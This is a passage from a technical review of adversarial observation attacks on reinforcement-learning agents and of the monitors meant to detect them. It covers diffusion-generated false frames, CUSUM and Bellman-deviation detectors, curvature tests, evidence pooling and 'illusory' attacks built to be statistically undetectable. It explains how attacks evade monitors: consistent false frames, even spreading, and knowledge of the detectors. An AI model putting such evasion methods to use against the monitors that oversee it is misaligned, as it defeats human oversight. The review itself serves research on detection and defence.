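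The "uniform" comparison attacks in the 2022 and 2023 papers differ from the uniform attack of Huang and colleagues, which perturbs every frame. An attack on every step has an attack rate of 1, so its success rate minus its attack rate cannot exceed zero, and its total on either measure cannot exceed 0.5. But the "uniform" attack in Pong scores 0.653 in the 2023 paper and 0.81 in the 2022 paper, so it can have attacked at most 69% of steps in the first case and 38% in the second.

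Neither team ran a monitor. Their results, like the efficiency score that Fan and colleagues used for simulated cars, measure how much harm an attacker can do per attacked step. A reader could easily take "stealthiness" in a results table to mean that someone tried to detect the attack.

### SHIFT at four frequencies

Sun and colleagues tested their attack, SHIFT, against monitors and also varied the attack frequency, but in separate experiments. SHIFT generates false frames with a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a realistic image is left. The model learns from unattacked play to predict the likely next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, the attacker steers the model toward frames that mislead the agent into a bad action.

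SHIFT has two variants. SHIFT-O bases each false frame on what really happened and changes a detail, for example by adding a car to the road in the game Freeway. SHIFT-I bases each false frame on what the agent has already been shown, so the false frames are consistent with each other but can drift far from reality. In a driving simulator, it can show the agent frames in which the car has already passed a crosswalk that is still ahead.

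Both variants attack when the gap in value between the agent's best and worst actions is unusually large, up to a set share of steps. The table gives the average reward at four settings of that share, with lower rewards meaning more harm. DMBP, a defense that uses its own diffusion model to reconstruct the true frame, protected the agents.

| Game and variant | No attack | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
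|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, SHIFT-O | 21.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | −12.6 | −14.0 |
| Pong, SHIFT-I | 21.0 | −20.4 | −20.2 | −20.6 | −20.6 |
| Freeway, SHIFT-O | 34.1 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 22.0 |
| Freeway, SHIFT-I | 34.1 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 19.2 |
| Doom, SHIFT-O | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 65.2 | −184.8 |
| Doom, SHIFT-I | 75.4 | −101.6 | −256.2 | −239.8 | −302.0 |
| AirSim driving, SHIFT-O | 40.3 | 28.1 | 22.8 | 19.2 | 20.8 |
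| AirSim driving, SHIFT-I | 40.3 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

At an attack frequency of 0.15, SHIFT-I did nearly as much harm in Pong as it did at 1.0, about 84% as much in AirSim and about 47% as much in Doom. In Freeway, it did more harm at 0.15 than at 1.0. But SHIFT-I is the version that keeps sending invented frames between strikes, so the attack is not rare even at 0.15. The frequency is only how often the attacker steers those frames toward a bad action.

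SHIFT-O passes on the true frame when it isn't striking, so for this variant the frequency really is the attack fraction ν. Here, attacking less often usually cost the attacker something. At 0.15, SHIFT-O reduced the reward by about 62% as much as the full attack in Pong, 21% as much in Freeway and less than 2% as much in Doom. (The Doom rewards vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 200 for several entries, but the gap between 65.2 and −184.8 is still large.)

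The effect of attacking less often also varies widely among agents without a defense. Attacking a quarter of the frames did nearly as much damage as the full attack in Pong, but in Doom it lowered the reward only from 75.4 to 55.0, while the full attack lowered it to −354.0. An attacker in Doom who limited the attack to a quarter of the frames to avoid detection would therefore have given up about 95% of the damage.

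### SHIFT against two monitors

Sun and colleagues ran the detection experiment only on Freeway. Both monitors use the Wasserstein-1 distance to measure how much the picture changes from one observed frame to the next. If brightness were sand, this distance would depend on how much sand has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other.

One monitor raises an alarm after three abnormal changes in a row. A change is abnormal if it exceeds the median for clean play by more than five median absolute deviations, a measure of normal spread. The other is CUSUM, with a drift of 1.5 and a threshold of 3. The raw distances are around 0.001, far below that drift, so the team must have rescaled them first.

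The two monitors agreed on all 11 attacks tested. In the table, PGD, MinBest and PA-AD are conventional attacks that add noise to the image. "Small" means a change of at most 1 brightness level out of 255, and "large" means at most 15. The distances come from a different comparison in the same paper that used a defended agent.

| Attack | Average distance between frames (× 0.001) | Result |
|---|---|---|
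| PGD, small | 0.81 | Missed |
| PGD, large | 1.63 | Detected |
| MinBest, small | 0.88 | Detected |
| MinBest, large | 1.75 | Detected |
| PA-AD, small | 0.82 | Missed |
| PA-AD, large | 1.34 | Detected |
| PA-AD with linked perturbations, large | 1.63 | Detected |
| Rotating the image by 1 degree | 0.80 | Missed |
| Shifting the image slightly | 0.80 | Missed |
| SHIFT-O at frequency 1.0 | 0.89 | Missed |
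| SHIFT-I at frequency 1.0 | 0.84 | Missed |

The monitors missed SHIFT, but SHIFT attacked at every step, so the experiment did not test whether attacking less often makes detection harder. If anything, it is a counterexample to the idea that attacking at every step leads to detection, since six of the 11 attacks went undetected at that frequency.

In this experiment, detection depended mainly on the size of the perturbation. The monitors caught all four large noise attacks and missed two of the three small ones. They detected the third, MinBest, so a small limit on brightness changes does not guarantee stealth. MinBest's average distance of 0.88 is almost the same as SHIFT-O's 0.89, yet SHIFT-O went undetected. MinBest may have made bursts of larger changes that don't show in the average, or both attacks may have been close to the detection threshold. A result of only "detected" or "undetected"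 is not enough to tell which.

The paper also gives no false alarm rate for either monitor. A monitor set to avoid almost all false alarms could easily miss SHIFT, and a more sensitive setting might catch it. Without that rate, the result applies only to the settings tested.

A monitor that misses SHIFT-O at an attack frequency of 1.0 might still detect it at 0.25, because these monitors compare neighboring frames, and an isolated false frame can stand out from the genuine ones on either side. For example, rotating every frame by the same angle hardly affects the change between frames, which may be why the monitors missed it, but rotating only some frames would make the picture jump.

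An attack that already evades detection at full frequency is also a poor choice for testing whether attacking less often helps, because its detection rate can't fall much further. The large PGD attack would be more informative. The monitors detected it when it struck every frame, so one could lower its frequency and see when they stop detecting it. The team has published its code, which should make this test easier to run.

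### What the other SHIFT measurements add

Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier using DIRE, a method for recognizing images made by diffusion models. In Pong, it flagged 97.6% of ordinary diffusion images but only 3.2% of SHIFT-O frames and 3.6% of SHIFT-I frames. In Freeway, the figures were 95.5%, 4.2% and 4.7%. They suspect that steering the model toward harmful frames makes its output look less like typical diffusion images.

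These per-frame rates can be used to estimate how attack frequency might affect detection. Suppose that the classifier flags 1% of genuine frames, a rate the paper does not report, and that flags at different steps are independent. A clean 1,000-step game of Pong would then have about 10 flags, with a standard deviation of about 3. SHIFT-O would produce about 32 flags if it attacked every frame, which an operator who counts flags would notice. If it attacked a quarter of the frames, there would be about 15 or 16 flags, which could occasionally happen by chance. If the classifier instead flags 3% of genuine frames, SHIFT-O would be nearly undetectable at any frequency. A detector that seems to fail completely on single frames could therefore still show a large effect of frequency, depending on how often it flags genuine frames.

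The paper's other evidence of stealth concerns image quality. For example, an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, had an average error of 1.02 on SHIFT-O frames and 3.45 on small PGD frames. Autoencoders reconstruct familiar images better, so a low error suggests that a frame looks normal. But SHIFT uses the autoencoder's error to refine its frames as it generates them, so their low error is not surprising. A monitor the attacker had not prepared for might be harder to fool.

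Sun and colleagues also argue that existing attacks can achieve at most two of three things: changing the meaning of an image, staying consistent with earlier frames and staying close to the truth. SHIFT-I does not stay close to the truth, so an agent could discover the attack if it receives even one true frame before the attack succeeds. SHIFT-O stays closer to the truth but is somewhat less consistent with earlier frames.

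### Slow and fast attacks on a mixing plant

The closest thing to a comparison of attack frequencies comes from industrial control. In *Baiting AI*, which concerns water treatment and similar industries, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained software attackers to wear out equipment and spoil the product in a plant that mixes liquids. They tested the attacks on a physical rig with two supply tanks and a mixing tank. They used five neural networks of different designs to monitor for attacks.

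The team compared a "low and slow" strategy, which makes small changes that build up over time, with a "smash and grab" strategy, which takes bolder actions for a quick effect. As a baseline, the team tested an attacker that interfered at random, and the five detectors caught between 84% and 99% of its activity.

The trained attackers did better, but the benefit of attacking slowly depended on what they knew about the detectors. The table gives the range of recall (the share of malicious activity flagged) across the five detectors.

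| Attacker's knowledge of the detectors | Smash and grab | Low and slow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7–70.1% | 69.2–69.8% |
| Partial | 59.4–60.4% | 28.2–36.9% |
| Complete | 0.16–0.24% | 0.05–0.10% |

(For one detector, the paper prints a recall of 29.4% against the smash-and-grab attacker with partial knowledge. The precision and the combined score printed beside it imply 59.4%, which is the figure used here.)

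Without knowledge of the detectors, the slow attacker gained less than one percentage point on average. It also did less damage, pushing the plant about 3% away from its targets over 100 runs, compared with 9% for the fast attacker. With complete knowledge, both attackers were practically undetectable, so knowing the detectors mattered far more for stealth than pace did.

Partial knowledge seems to support the claim, because recall was roughly half as high for the slow attacker. However, the detectors' precision, the share of their flags that were right, was about 51% for the fast attacker and 54% to 56% for the slow one, which does not fit the simple explanation that slow attacks are harder to see. If the detectors had missed more of the slow attack but raised as many false flags as they did for the fast one, precision would have fallen to between 33% and 39%. For precision to rise, the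 false alarm rate must also have fallen by about half, assuming that malicious activity made up the same share of the test data for both strategies.

The detectors therefore flagged less of everything, including normal activity. A detector that flags activity half as readily will miss more attacks at any attack frequency, so the paper's figures cannot be used to separate the effect of the slow strategy from that of the detectors' reduced flagging.

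The nearly equal detection results for attackers without any knowledge are also hard to interpret. If half of the test data was malicious, a precision of about 51% and a recall of about 70% imply that the detectors flagged roughly 68% of normal activity. Detectors that barely distinguish attacks from normal operation will give similar results for any two strategies.

Even with perfect detectors, the experiment would not isolate the effect of attack frequency. Pasikhani and colleagues describe the two strategies as broad categories whose actions differ in timing, size and stealth, so the slow attacker may have evaded detection because it struck less often, because each strike was smaller or because it chose better moments. They state that controlling how often the attacker intervenes is critical for avoiding detection, but they do not report recall at different frequencies.

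Another result suggests that an attack can do more harm without being detected more often. The team varied how strongly the slow attacker's training rewarded disruption relative to stealth. As the weight on disruption increased from 0.40 to 0.70, the loss of throughput more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%, while the stealth score (one minus the average recall) stayed between 0.84 and 0.88. These scores imply a recall of only 12% to 16%, so they come from different conditions than most of the results in the table.

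### Monitors tested at one attack frequency

Other experiments with monitors measured different things. Lin, Liu and colleagues measured the precision of their visual foresight detector, which compares each frame with a predicted one, by attacking each step with probability 0.5. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen reported the share of altered frames their detector caught, as did He and colleagues. That share measures how recognizable an altered frame is, but not how many such frames an episode contains.

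A detection rate for single frames can be used to calculate the result for any attack fraction only if the rate stays the same as the fraction changes. For visual foresight it may not, because the detector predicts each frame from earlier ones. If a prediction uses three earlier frames, the chance that all three are genuine rises from 12.5% when half of all frames are false to 97% when 1% are false. The predictions should then be more accurate, and a single false frame might stand out more clearly.

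The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but a perturbation that evades it once is likely to evade it again. A test on whole episodes can check this assumption, unlike a test on separate frames.

Kurt and colleagues' power-grid experiment and Russo and Proutiere's warehouse experiment don't settle the question either, because neither team varied the frequency of a given attack. But Russo and Proutiere compared the detection delays of attacks that do similar harm, which is a better way to judge stealth than counting attacks.

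### An experiment that would isolate frequency

A direct test would apply one method of altering observations, at a fixed strength, to several fractions of steps, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 100%. At each fraction below 100%, the researcher would also vary the arrangement, using a single consecutive run, regular spacing, random steps and steps chosen to do the most harm. Comparing fractions with random timing would show the effect of attack frequency, and comparing arrangements at the same fraction would show the effect of spacing.

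Every monitor would need the same false alarm rate, set on clean episodes before the attacks begin and not changed afterward. Estimating a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 steps to within about 20% would take about 25 false alarms, or 250,000 clean steps. The comparison should include at least one monitor that judges steps separately and one that adds up evidence, because the calculations predict different results for them.

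Running each test in two ways would help. In the first, the researcher records clean episodes and inserts false frames into the recordings, so the agent can't react to them. Any difference in detection then comes from the altered frames alone. In the second, the agent acts on what it sees. A misled agent may reach unusual situations where even genuine frames look abnormal, and an attack that misleads it more often could produce more of this indirect evidence.

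Tests also need enough episodes. If a monitor raises no alarm in ten attacked episodes, its true chance of detecting the attack could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Reliably distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 60% would take nearly 400 episodes per condition.

The most important measurement would be the harm done before the alarm. Detection delay alone makes rare attacks look more effective, because it includes the steps on which the attacker does nothing. In the earlier CUSUM example, an attacker who struck 1% of steps instead of 10% took about five times as long to trigger the alarm but struck about half as many times before it. If each strike did equal harm, that attacker would do about half as much damage.

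Those figures are predictions, and an experiment could prove them wrong, because real residuals do not follow a normal distribution and attackers who pick harmful moments do not strike at random. A second round of tests could let the attacker adjust the perturbation strength at each frequency so that all the attacks did the same total harm. This would show whether a few strong strikes are harder to detect than many weak ones.

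## Which monitors can catch rare attacks?

Rani and Franceschetti designed Bellman deviation detection to catch man-in-the-middle attacks, and its guarantee extends to attackers who are active only part of the time. The method doesn't need a model of the environment because it checks the incoming signal against the agent's own estimates of future reward.

### Checking the signal against the agent's estimates

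The agent has learned Q̂(x, u), an estimate of the total reward it can expect if it takes action u in state x and acts as well as possible afterward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. V̂(x) is the highest Q̂(x, u) over all actions u. If the estimates are correct, they satisfy the Bellman equation, meaning that the value of an action equals, on average, the reward it brings plus γ times the value of the next state.

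The detector tests whether the signal satisfies the equation:

1. After each step, it calculates the deviation, Q̂(x, u) − reward − γV̂(next state).
2. It adds the deviation to a running total for that pair of state and action, and counts the visit.
3. It divides each total by its count, and discards pairs with too few visits for a reliable average.
4. It declares an attack if the largest remaining average, ignoring its sign, is above (1 + γ)ε.

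The deviation is the negative of the temporal-difference error, which many reinforcement learning algorithms already compute. Suppose γ is 0.4 and the agent expects a total of 6 from an action. If it receives a reward of 4 and reaches a state worth 5, the deviation is 6 − 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0. If it receives the same reward but reaches a state worth only 2.5, the deviation is 1. A single deviation of 1 could be bad luck, because the next state is partly random, but an average of 1 over many visits means something is wrong with the estimates or the signal.

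The threshold allows for errors in the estimates. ε is the largest error in Q̂ for any pair. Without an attack, the error in Q̂ can shift a pair's average deviation from zero by at most ε, and the error in V̂ can shift it by at most another γε. The agent doesn't know ε exactly, so it has to use an overestimate.

An attacker with an imperfect model of the plant adds a further shift. For each pair, one can calculate the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, first with the plant's true behavior and then with the attacker's version of it. Φ is the smallest difference between the two for any pair. Under a continuous attack, every average is therefore at least Φ − (1 + γ)ε in size. This is above the threshold if

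Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

which is the condition given earlier for guaranteed detection without false alarms. The detector may also work when the condition fails, because Φ is the smallest shift and the detector uses the largest average. An attacker who has modeled one pair perfectly has a Φ of zero, but a bad mistake about another pair can still give the attack away.

Rani and Franceschetti simulated an agent that walks along a line of 11 positions, gets the highest reward at the center, and often lands a step or two off course. In one test, the agent learned from 5,000 steps and the attacker from 1,000, and the detector caught the attack. They then varied both learning times, running 1,000 trials for each combination. The learning time the agent needed for detection grew in proportion to the attacker's, as their theory predicts.

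### Attacking part of the time

If the attacker is active for only a fraction ν of the time, clean deviations dilute the average. The shift shrinks from Φ to νΦ, and Rani and Franceschetti prove that the condition becomes

νΦ > 2(1 + γ)ε

With γ = 0.4, ε = 0.1 and Φ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.28, so the guarantee covers only attackers who are active more than 28% of the time. Halving ε to 0.05 halves this threshold to 14%.

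Better estimates require more training. In the formula that Rani and Franceschetti use for learning time, the number of training steps grows with 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as much training. To cover an attacker who is active 1% of the time, the agent in this example would need an ε of about 0.0036, which takes nearly 800 times as much training as an ε of 0.1. The same formula contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³. The simulations used γ = 0.4, but many agents use a value near 0.99. Raising γ from 0.4 to 0.99 would multiply the training time by about 216,000 for the same ε.

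The theorem describes what happens as the observation time grows without bound. It does not give a detection delay, and none of the reported simulations varied ν. A longer record does not lower the 28% limit, because averaging over more steps does not remove the agent's learning error, and the detector can't distinguish a small shift from that error. An ideal monitor, which has an exact model of normal data, does eventually detect any fixed attack fraction, as the square-root boundary implies.

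A defender with a record known to be free of attacks could probably avoid this problem. The learning error shifts each pair's average by a fixed amount, so the defender could measure the averages on that record and watch for later changes. Rani and Franceschetti did not test this variant, and it would raise false alarms if the plant changed, for example through wear.

### Why a timed attack is predictable

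The theorem's proof is valid only if the attacker spreads the attacks evenly over all states and actions, a condition the theorem does not state. The proof needs this condition because, in the appendix, Rani and Franceschetti divide the deviations for each state-action pair into attacked and clean ones, then set the attacked share to ν for every pair.

A timed attack is spread very unevenly over time. In the earlier Pong example, the attacker needs to attack 42 steps to win a whole game and picks them from the 100 steps at which the ball is close to the agent's paddle. The attacker therefore attacks 4.2% of all steps but 42% of those 100. An average over all steps would be far below the 28% limit given above, while a separate average over the steps with the ball close would be above it.

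The theorem's conclusion seems to hold even when attacks are spread unevenly. The overall fraction ν is an average of the fractions for the individual pairs, weighted by how often the agent visits each one, so at least one pair must have a fraction of ν or more. Spreading the attacks evenly therefore hides them best from this detector, and concentrating them at critical moments makes them easier to detect. This is an inference from the proof, and Rani and Franceschetti did not simulate a timed attack.

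A defender can often work out which states are critical, because attackers tend to find them using the agent's own output. Lin and colleagues' rule uses the agent's action probabilities, and Sun and colleagues' attack uses the gap in value between the agent's best and worst actions. The defender has the same network and can calculate the same numbers. At an attack frequency of 0.15, nearly all of Sun and colleagues' strikes should be in the top 15% of steps by this gap, so a monitor could keep separate statistics for those steps.

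The most obvious difficulty, however, is that the detector discards rarely visited pairs, which may be the critical ones. A good driver is seldom close to a collision, so the agent has few deviations to average for those states. Suppose that individual deviations have a standard deviation of 1, and that the attacker strikes on every visit to a certain pair. In the example, the average is at most 0.14 without an attack and at least 0.86 with one. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 70 visits, or about 70 games if the pair comes up once per game.

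Keeping a table of every pair is also impractical when the states are images, because the agent may never receive exactly the same image twice. Rani and Franceschetti leave large and continuous state spaces to future work. A defender could group similar states, for example by the ball's distance from the paddle, but each group would then mix attacked states with unattacked ones.

Finally, the monitor has to sort steps by what the agent observed, which the attacker controls. If the attacker erases a pedestrian from a crosswalk, the monitor would group that step with steps from empty streets, where thousands of clean frames dilute the evidence. Sorting by the previous frame would help if that frame was genuine.

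### A fault tied to one action

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight monitors on faults that resemble this kind of attack. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft using a main engine and two side engines. One fault multiplies every change in the craft's position, speed and angle by a constant. Another does this only on steps when the agent fires the main engine. Each fault was tested in 20 episodes of up to 500 steps and began at step 166.

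The team scored the monitors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a monitor gives a step after the fault began a higher residual than the same step of a clean flight. Guessing scores 0.5. The best monitor predicted the next state from the current state and action. It scored 0.927 on the constant fault but only 0.636 on the fault tied to the main engine. On each of the other eight faults tested, at least one monitor scored higher than 0.636.

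Part of the drop comes from the scoring, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that intermittent tampering is harder to detect. The benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as faulty, including those on which the main engine is off. If a share p of the steps labeled faulty is altered and the rest look normal, a perfect monitor scores 0.5 + p/2. A perfect monitor would score 0.636 if the agent fired the main engine on 27% of those steps, but the paper does not report how often it did.

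The best monitor's alarm threshold was the highest residual it had produced on a separate set of clean data. It raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes with the main-engine fault. Its residuals may well have been higher than usual whenever the engine fired, but it checked each step separately. Averaging the residuals by action, as Bellman deviation detection does, might have revealed the fault.

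CUSUM did badly for a different reason. It raised an alarm about 146 steps after the main-engine fault began, sooner than any other monitor, but its AUROC of 0.470 was slightly worse than guessing. Even on clean flights, its running sum tended to be higher late in the episode than early on, probably because it reacted to the normal differences between descending and landing. Comparing each step only with similar states would remove much of this variation, which is another reason to keep separate statistics.

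### Recognizing a single altered input

Averaging takes time, so a monitor that has to stop an attack of one or two steps needs to recognize individual altered inputs. Attackers usually construct a false frame by searching near the true frame for one that makes the agent prefer a wrong action. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's 2023 curvature test, which did well in Pong, exploits this method.

The test starts from a loss, a number that is small when the agent strongly prefers its chosen action. It uses the slope of the loss at the observed frame to predict the loss after a small, specially chosen change to the frame. It then makes the change and measures how far the actual loss is from the prediction, which shows how the loss curves. At a genuine frame, the actual loss is usually well below the prediction, so the loss curves downward. An attacker's search tends to stop at a low point, where the loss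 can't curve downward as sharply, so the gap is smaller. The monitor flags a frame if the gap is too far from its average on clean play. This takes one slope calculation and two runs of the agent's network, so the monitor can check every frame.

Across seven Atari games and six methods of altering frames, the curvature test caught between 69% and 100% of altered frames while flagging 1% of clean ones. Lin and colleagues' timed attacks and the critical point attack both use one of these methods, developed by Carlini and Wagner. The curvature test caught 71% to 99% of frames altered by that method, depending on the game, while an older detector designed for image classifiers caught less than 12% in every game.

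Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tried to defeat their own test by changing the attacker's search so that it reduced the curvature signal as well. They tried many settings, and the detection rate fell to between 38% and 85%, depending on the game. They limited the search to settings that kept at least 90% of the attack's effect, because the frames that were hardest to detect were also less likely to change the agent's action. This trade-off may be a serious problem for an attacker who strikes rarely, since each strike has to work.

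Newer attacks may not fit the curvature test's assumptions. For example, the mathematical argument for the test does not cover Sun and colleagues' attack, because that attack does not search close to the true frame.

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 used other detectors. He and colleagues used two, one that compares a frame statistically with natural frames and one that measures how differently an attack affects the layers of a network. The first caught 69% to 74% of the frames, depending on the game, from what appears to be Lin and colleagues' timed attack. Timing an attack doesn't make the altered frame look more normal. The two detectors caught only 35% to 47% of the frames from He and colleagues' own attack, which learns to coordinate its perturbations over time.

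*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each step for backdoor triggers, using a model's uncertainty as the warning sign. In tests on Pong and Breakout, it worked consistently for triggers from 3×3 to 6×6. It also tolerated random input noise up to a magnitude of about 0.2. This matters because a monitor that mistakes ordinary noise for a trigger would raise too many false alarms.

The detector in *GradID* (2025) caught more than 92% of altered images in one standard dataset of single photographs and 85% to 95% in another. Its thresholds are the 10th and 90th percentiles of a measured value. If these come from clean images and the detector flags everything outside them, it flags about 20% of clean images. At that rate, it would raise about 200 false alarms in a 1,000-step game of Pong, so a high detection rate on photographs is weak evidence that a detector could find two altered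 frames in a game.

### Pooling evidence across episodes

A defender who can wait may combine the flags from many games. Suppose an attacker attacks two steps in every game of Pong, enough to win a point. The table compares four monitors that each flag 1% of clean steps. The 30% detection rate comes from the earlier examples, and the 85% rate is the curvature test's result in Pong against Carlini and Wagner's method. Two of the monitors count only the flags at the 100 steps when the ball is close. The last column shows how many games each monitor must combine to detect the attack about 95% of the time, with a false alarm in at most 5% of equally large sets of clean games.

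| Detection rate per step | Steps counted | False flags per game | True flags per game | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All 1,000 | 10 | 0.6 | about 325 |
| 85% | All 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 | about 40 |
| 30% | 100 critical steps | 1 | 0.6 | about 40 |
| 85% | 100 critical steps | 1 | 1.7 | about 6 |

Pooling works because true flags accumulate in proportion to the number of games, while the random variation in false flags grows only with the square root of that number. In this example, watching only the critical steps helps about as much as using a far better detector, and doing both reduces the number of games needed from 325 to about six. These figures assume that flags are independent, that the attacker strikes only at critical steps and that the monitor identifies those steps correctly.

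The attacker can respond by attacking fewer games. If only one game in ten contains an attack, the monitor raises a tenth as many true flags per game and needs about a hundred times as many games. The number of games needed therefore grows with the square of how rare attacks are, whether they are rare across games or within a game.

If many copies of the agent run at once, a monitor that pools their data gathers evidence sooner. A company with 325 copies could collect the first row's evidence in the time it takes to play one game. But the attacker would also have won a point in each of the 325 games, so pooling shortens the time before the alarm without reducing the number of attacks that precede it.

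Pooling also magnifies small errors in the estimated false-flag rate. If a software update raises the rate from 1% to 1.1%, each game has one more false flag, which is more than the two-step attack adds in the first row. Pooling more games would not correct this, because the extra false flags accumulate as fast as the true ones. The operator could compare copies that received the same update, but that works only if the attacker targets only some of them.

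Bellman deviation detection has the same limitation. Combining the records of many copies would give the detector more visits to rare pairs, so it would have to discard fewer of them. But copies with the same learned estimates have the same learning error, so ε stays at 0.1 and the limit in the example stays at 28%. Training further on the combined records could reduce ε, but only if the records do not already contain the attack.

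A monitor that requires a fixed amount of evidence cannot detect an attack until it has collected that amount. *AdvQDet* (2024) gives an example from image classification, where an attacker sends a classifier many similar images and learns from its outputs. An older monitor has to compare each image with the previous 50, so for every attack tested, it needed more than 50 images on average to detect the attack. The paper also measures how often each monitor detects an attack within three or five images.

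Pooling evidence does not help against an attacker who strikes only once, because there are no other attacks to pool evidence from.

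## Can attacking rarely make an attack easier to notice?

Spacing out the attacked steps gives most of the monitors discussed so far less evidence, but it can give more to a monitor that checks whether each observation follows from the previous one. Suppose an attacker shows a Pong agent realistic frames in which the ball is on the wrong side of the screen. The ball jumps across the screen when the false frames begin and jumps back when they end. If the false frames are consistent with each other, the ball moves normally in between, so a run of ten produces two jumps, while ten isolated false frames produce twenty.

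### Breaks at the edges of an attack

Suppose the monitor flags 30% of breaks and 1% of genuine transitions, as in the earlier Pong examples. Two breaks are then as hard to notice as the two-step attack was. Twenty breaks add about six flags to the usual ten, an increase of nearly two standard deviations.

The difference is smaller if the attacker makes each false frame independently. Every transition within the run is then also a break, so a run of ten false frames produces eleven breaks, while ten isolated ones still produce twenty.

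If neighboring false frames are consistent with each other, a break occurs only when one of two neighboring steps is attacked and the other is not. For an attacker who strikes at random with attack fraction ν, the probability of this is 2ν(1 − ν). A 1,000-step game therefore contains about 20 breaks at ν = 0.01, 180 at ν = 0.1, 500 at ν = 0.5, 180 at ν = 0.9 and none at ν = 1. Lowering ν from 1 increases the number of breaks until ν reaches one half, and reduces it only below that.

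A break helps the monitor only if it is larger than the normal change from one observation to the next. Faint noise on a few frames may not cause a change that large. The objection mainly concerns frames that look realistic on their own but show something untrue.

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which studies attacks on a power system, makes the same point about sensor readings. The readings form a time series, so a false one has to be plausible given the one before it. Otherwise, an operator might spot it just by plotting the data. The paper also reports that none of the attack studies it reviewed had tested whether their attacks were stealthy.

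### Attacks that preserve the whole sequence

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks that avoid such breaks. They consider the whole trajectory, which is the sequence of observations and actions in an episode. Let P₀ be the distribution of trajectories without an attack and P₁ the distribution of the trajectories that the agent observes under attack. An ε-illusory attack reduces the agent's reward as much as possible subject to

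KL(P₀, P₁) ≤ ε

This limits the evidence in a whole episode, whereas Russo and Proutiere's ε-stealthy attacks limit the evidence per step. If ε is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality implies that any monitor that watches one episode has a false alarm probability and a miss probability that add up to at least 0.9. A monitor that pools many episodes can still detect the attack eventually.

A perfect illusory attack has a KL divergence of zero, which means the two distributions are identical. No test of the agent's observations and actions can therefore do better than guessing, no matter how long the record is. Franzmeyer and colleagues also prove that an agent under attack faces the same learning problem as an agent in some ordinary environment with a hidden state. The hidden state can be so large that finding the agent's best policy is intractable, even if the agent knows the attacker's strategy.

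Their simplest example has one step. The system starts in state A in a third of episodes and in state B in the other two-thirds, and the agent picks one of two actions. An unconstrained attacker always reports the wrong state, which lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0. But the agent then observes A in two-thirds of episodes instead of one-third, which makes the attack detectable. The perfect illusory attacker reports B whenever the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The agent still observes A in a third of episodes, and its expected reward falls to 1/6.

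This attacker gives a false report in two-thirds of all episodes. Suppose a more cautious attacker lies only by reporting B in half of the episodes where the state is A, which makes a sixth of all reports false. The agent then observes A in a sixth of episodes instead of a third, and a monitor gains about 0.07 nats of evidence per episode. A monitor can therefore detect this attack, even though it uses false reports a quarter as often as the perfect attack, which is undetectable.

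### Detection by software and by people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), holding a pendulum upright, and moving two robots called Hopper and HalfCheetah. The monitor combined an existing anomaly detector with CUSUM and was tuned to raise an alarm in 3% of clean episodes. SA-MDP, the standard attack in the table, is learned and limits the size of each change but not its consistency. SA-MDP and the ε-illusory attack had the same size limit, while the perfect attack could make changes five times as large. Each cell gives the share of episodes with an alarm, then the agent's average reward.

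| Task | No attack | Standard attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%, 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%, 958 | 95.6%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

The monitor raised alarms about as often during perfect attacks as it did without an attack, as the theory predicts. The ε-illusory attacks did between 66% and nearly 100% as much harm as the standard attack. Perfect attacks did between 16% and 96% as much, with the lowest figure in Hopper.

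These attacks had no frequency limit, so an attacker could alter every observation. Doing so triggered an alarm in nearly all episodes if the false observations were inconsistent, but in almost none if they were consistent.

The team set the limit ε based on this detector's sensitivity in each task, so another detector might do better. In HalfCheetah, the monitor raised no alarms during ε-illusory attacks but did in 3.1% of clean episodes. The false observations may have been more regular than real ones, which a monitor that also checks for unusually low anomaly scores might detect.

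Small changes alone did not hide the other attacks. When the team reduced the size limit to a quarter, the monitor still detected the standard attack in 76% to 100% of episodes. It also detected 87% of another method's attacks in CartPole, even though they barely harmed the agent, which had an average reward of 485 out of 500.

Ten university students who did not know the study's purpose also judged videos of CartPole and the pendulum. They first watched the normal system, then said whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system. They judged 34% of clean clips to be different, compared with 32% of ε-illusory clips and more than 80% of clips from the two other attacks. The students evidently could not tell the ε-illusory clips from clean ones, but they also misjudged about a third of the clean clips, and ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

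### Why consistency favors an attack that never stops

In the four control tasks, the perfect illusory attack begins by showing the agent a mirror image of the true starting position. If the pole leans slightly left, for example, the agent observes it leaning slightly right. This is undetectable because both positions are equally likely. The attacker then runs a simulation that starts from the false position and responds to the agent's actions. The agent chooses its actions to control the simulated pole, but those actions also move the real one.

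Every observation in this attack is false. If the attacker stopped halfway, the next observation would show the real pole, probably in a different position from the simulated one. The attacker could switch back to real observations unnoticed only if the two positions happened to match, or if the environment were random enough to explain the jump.

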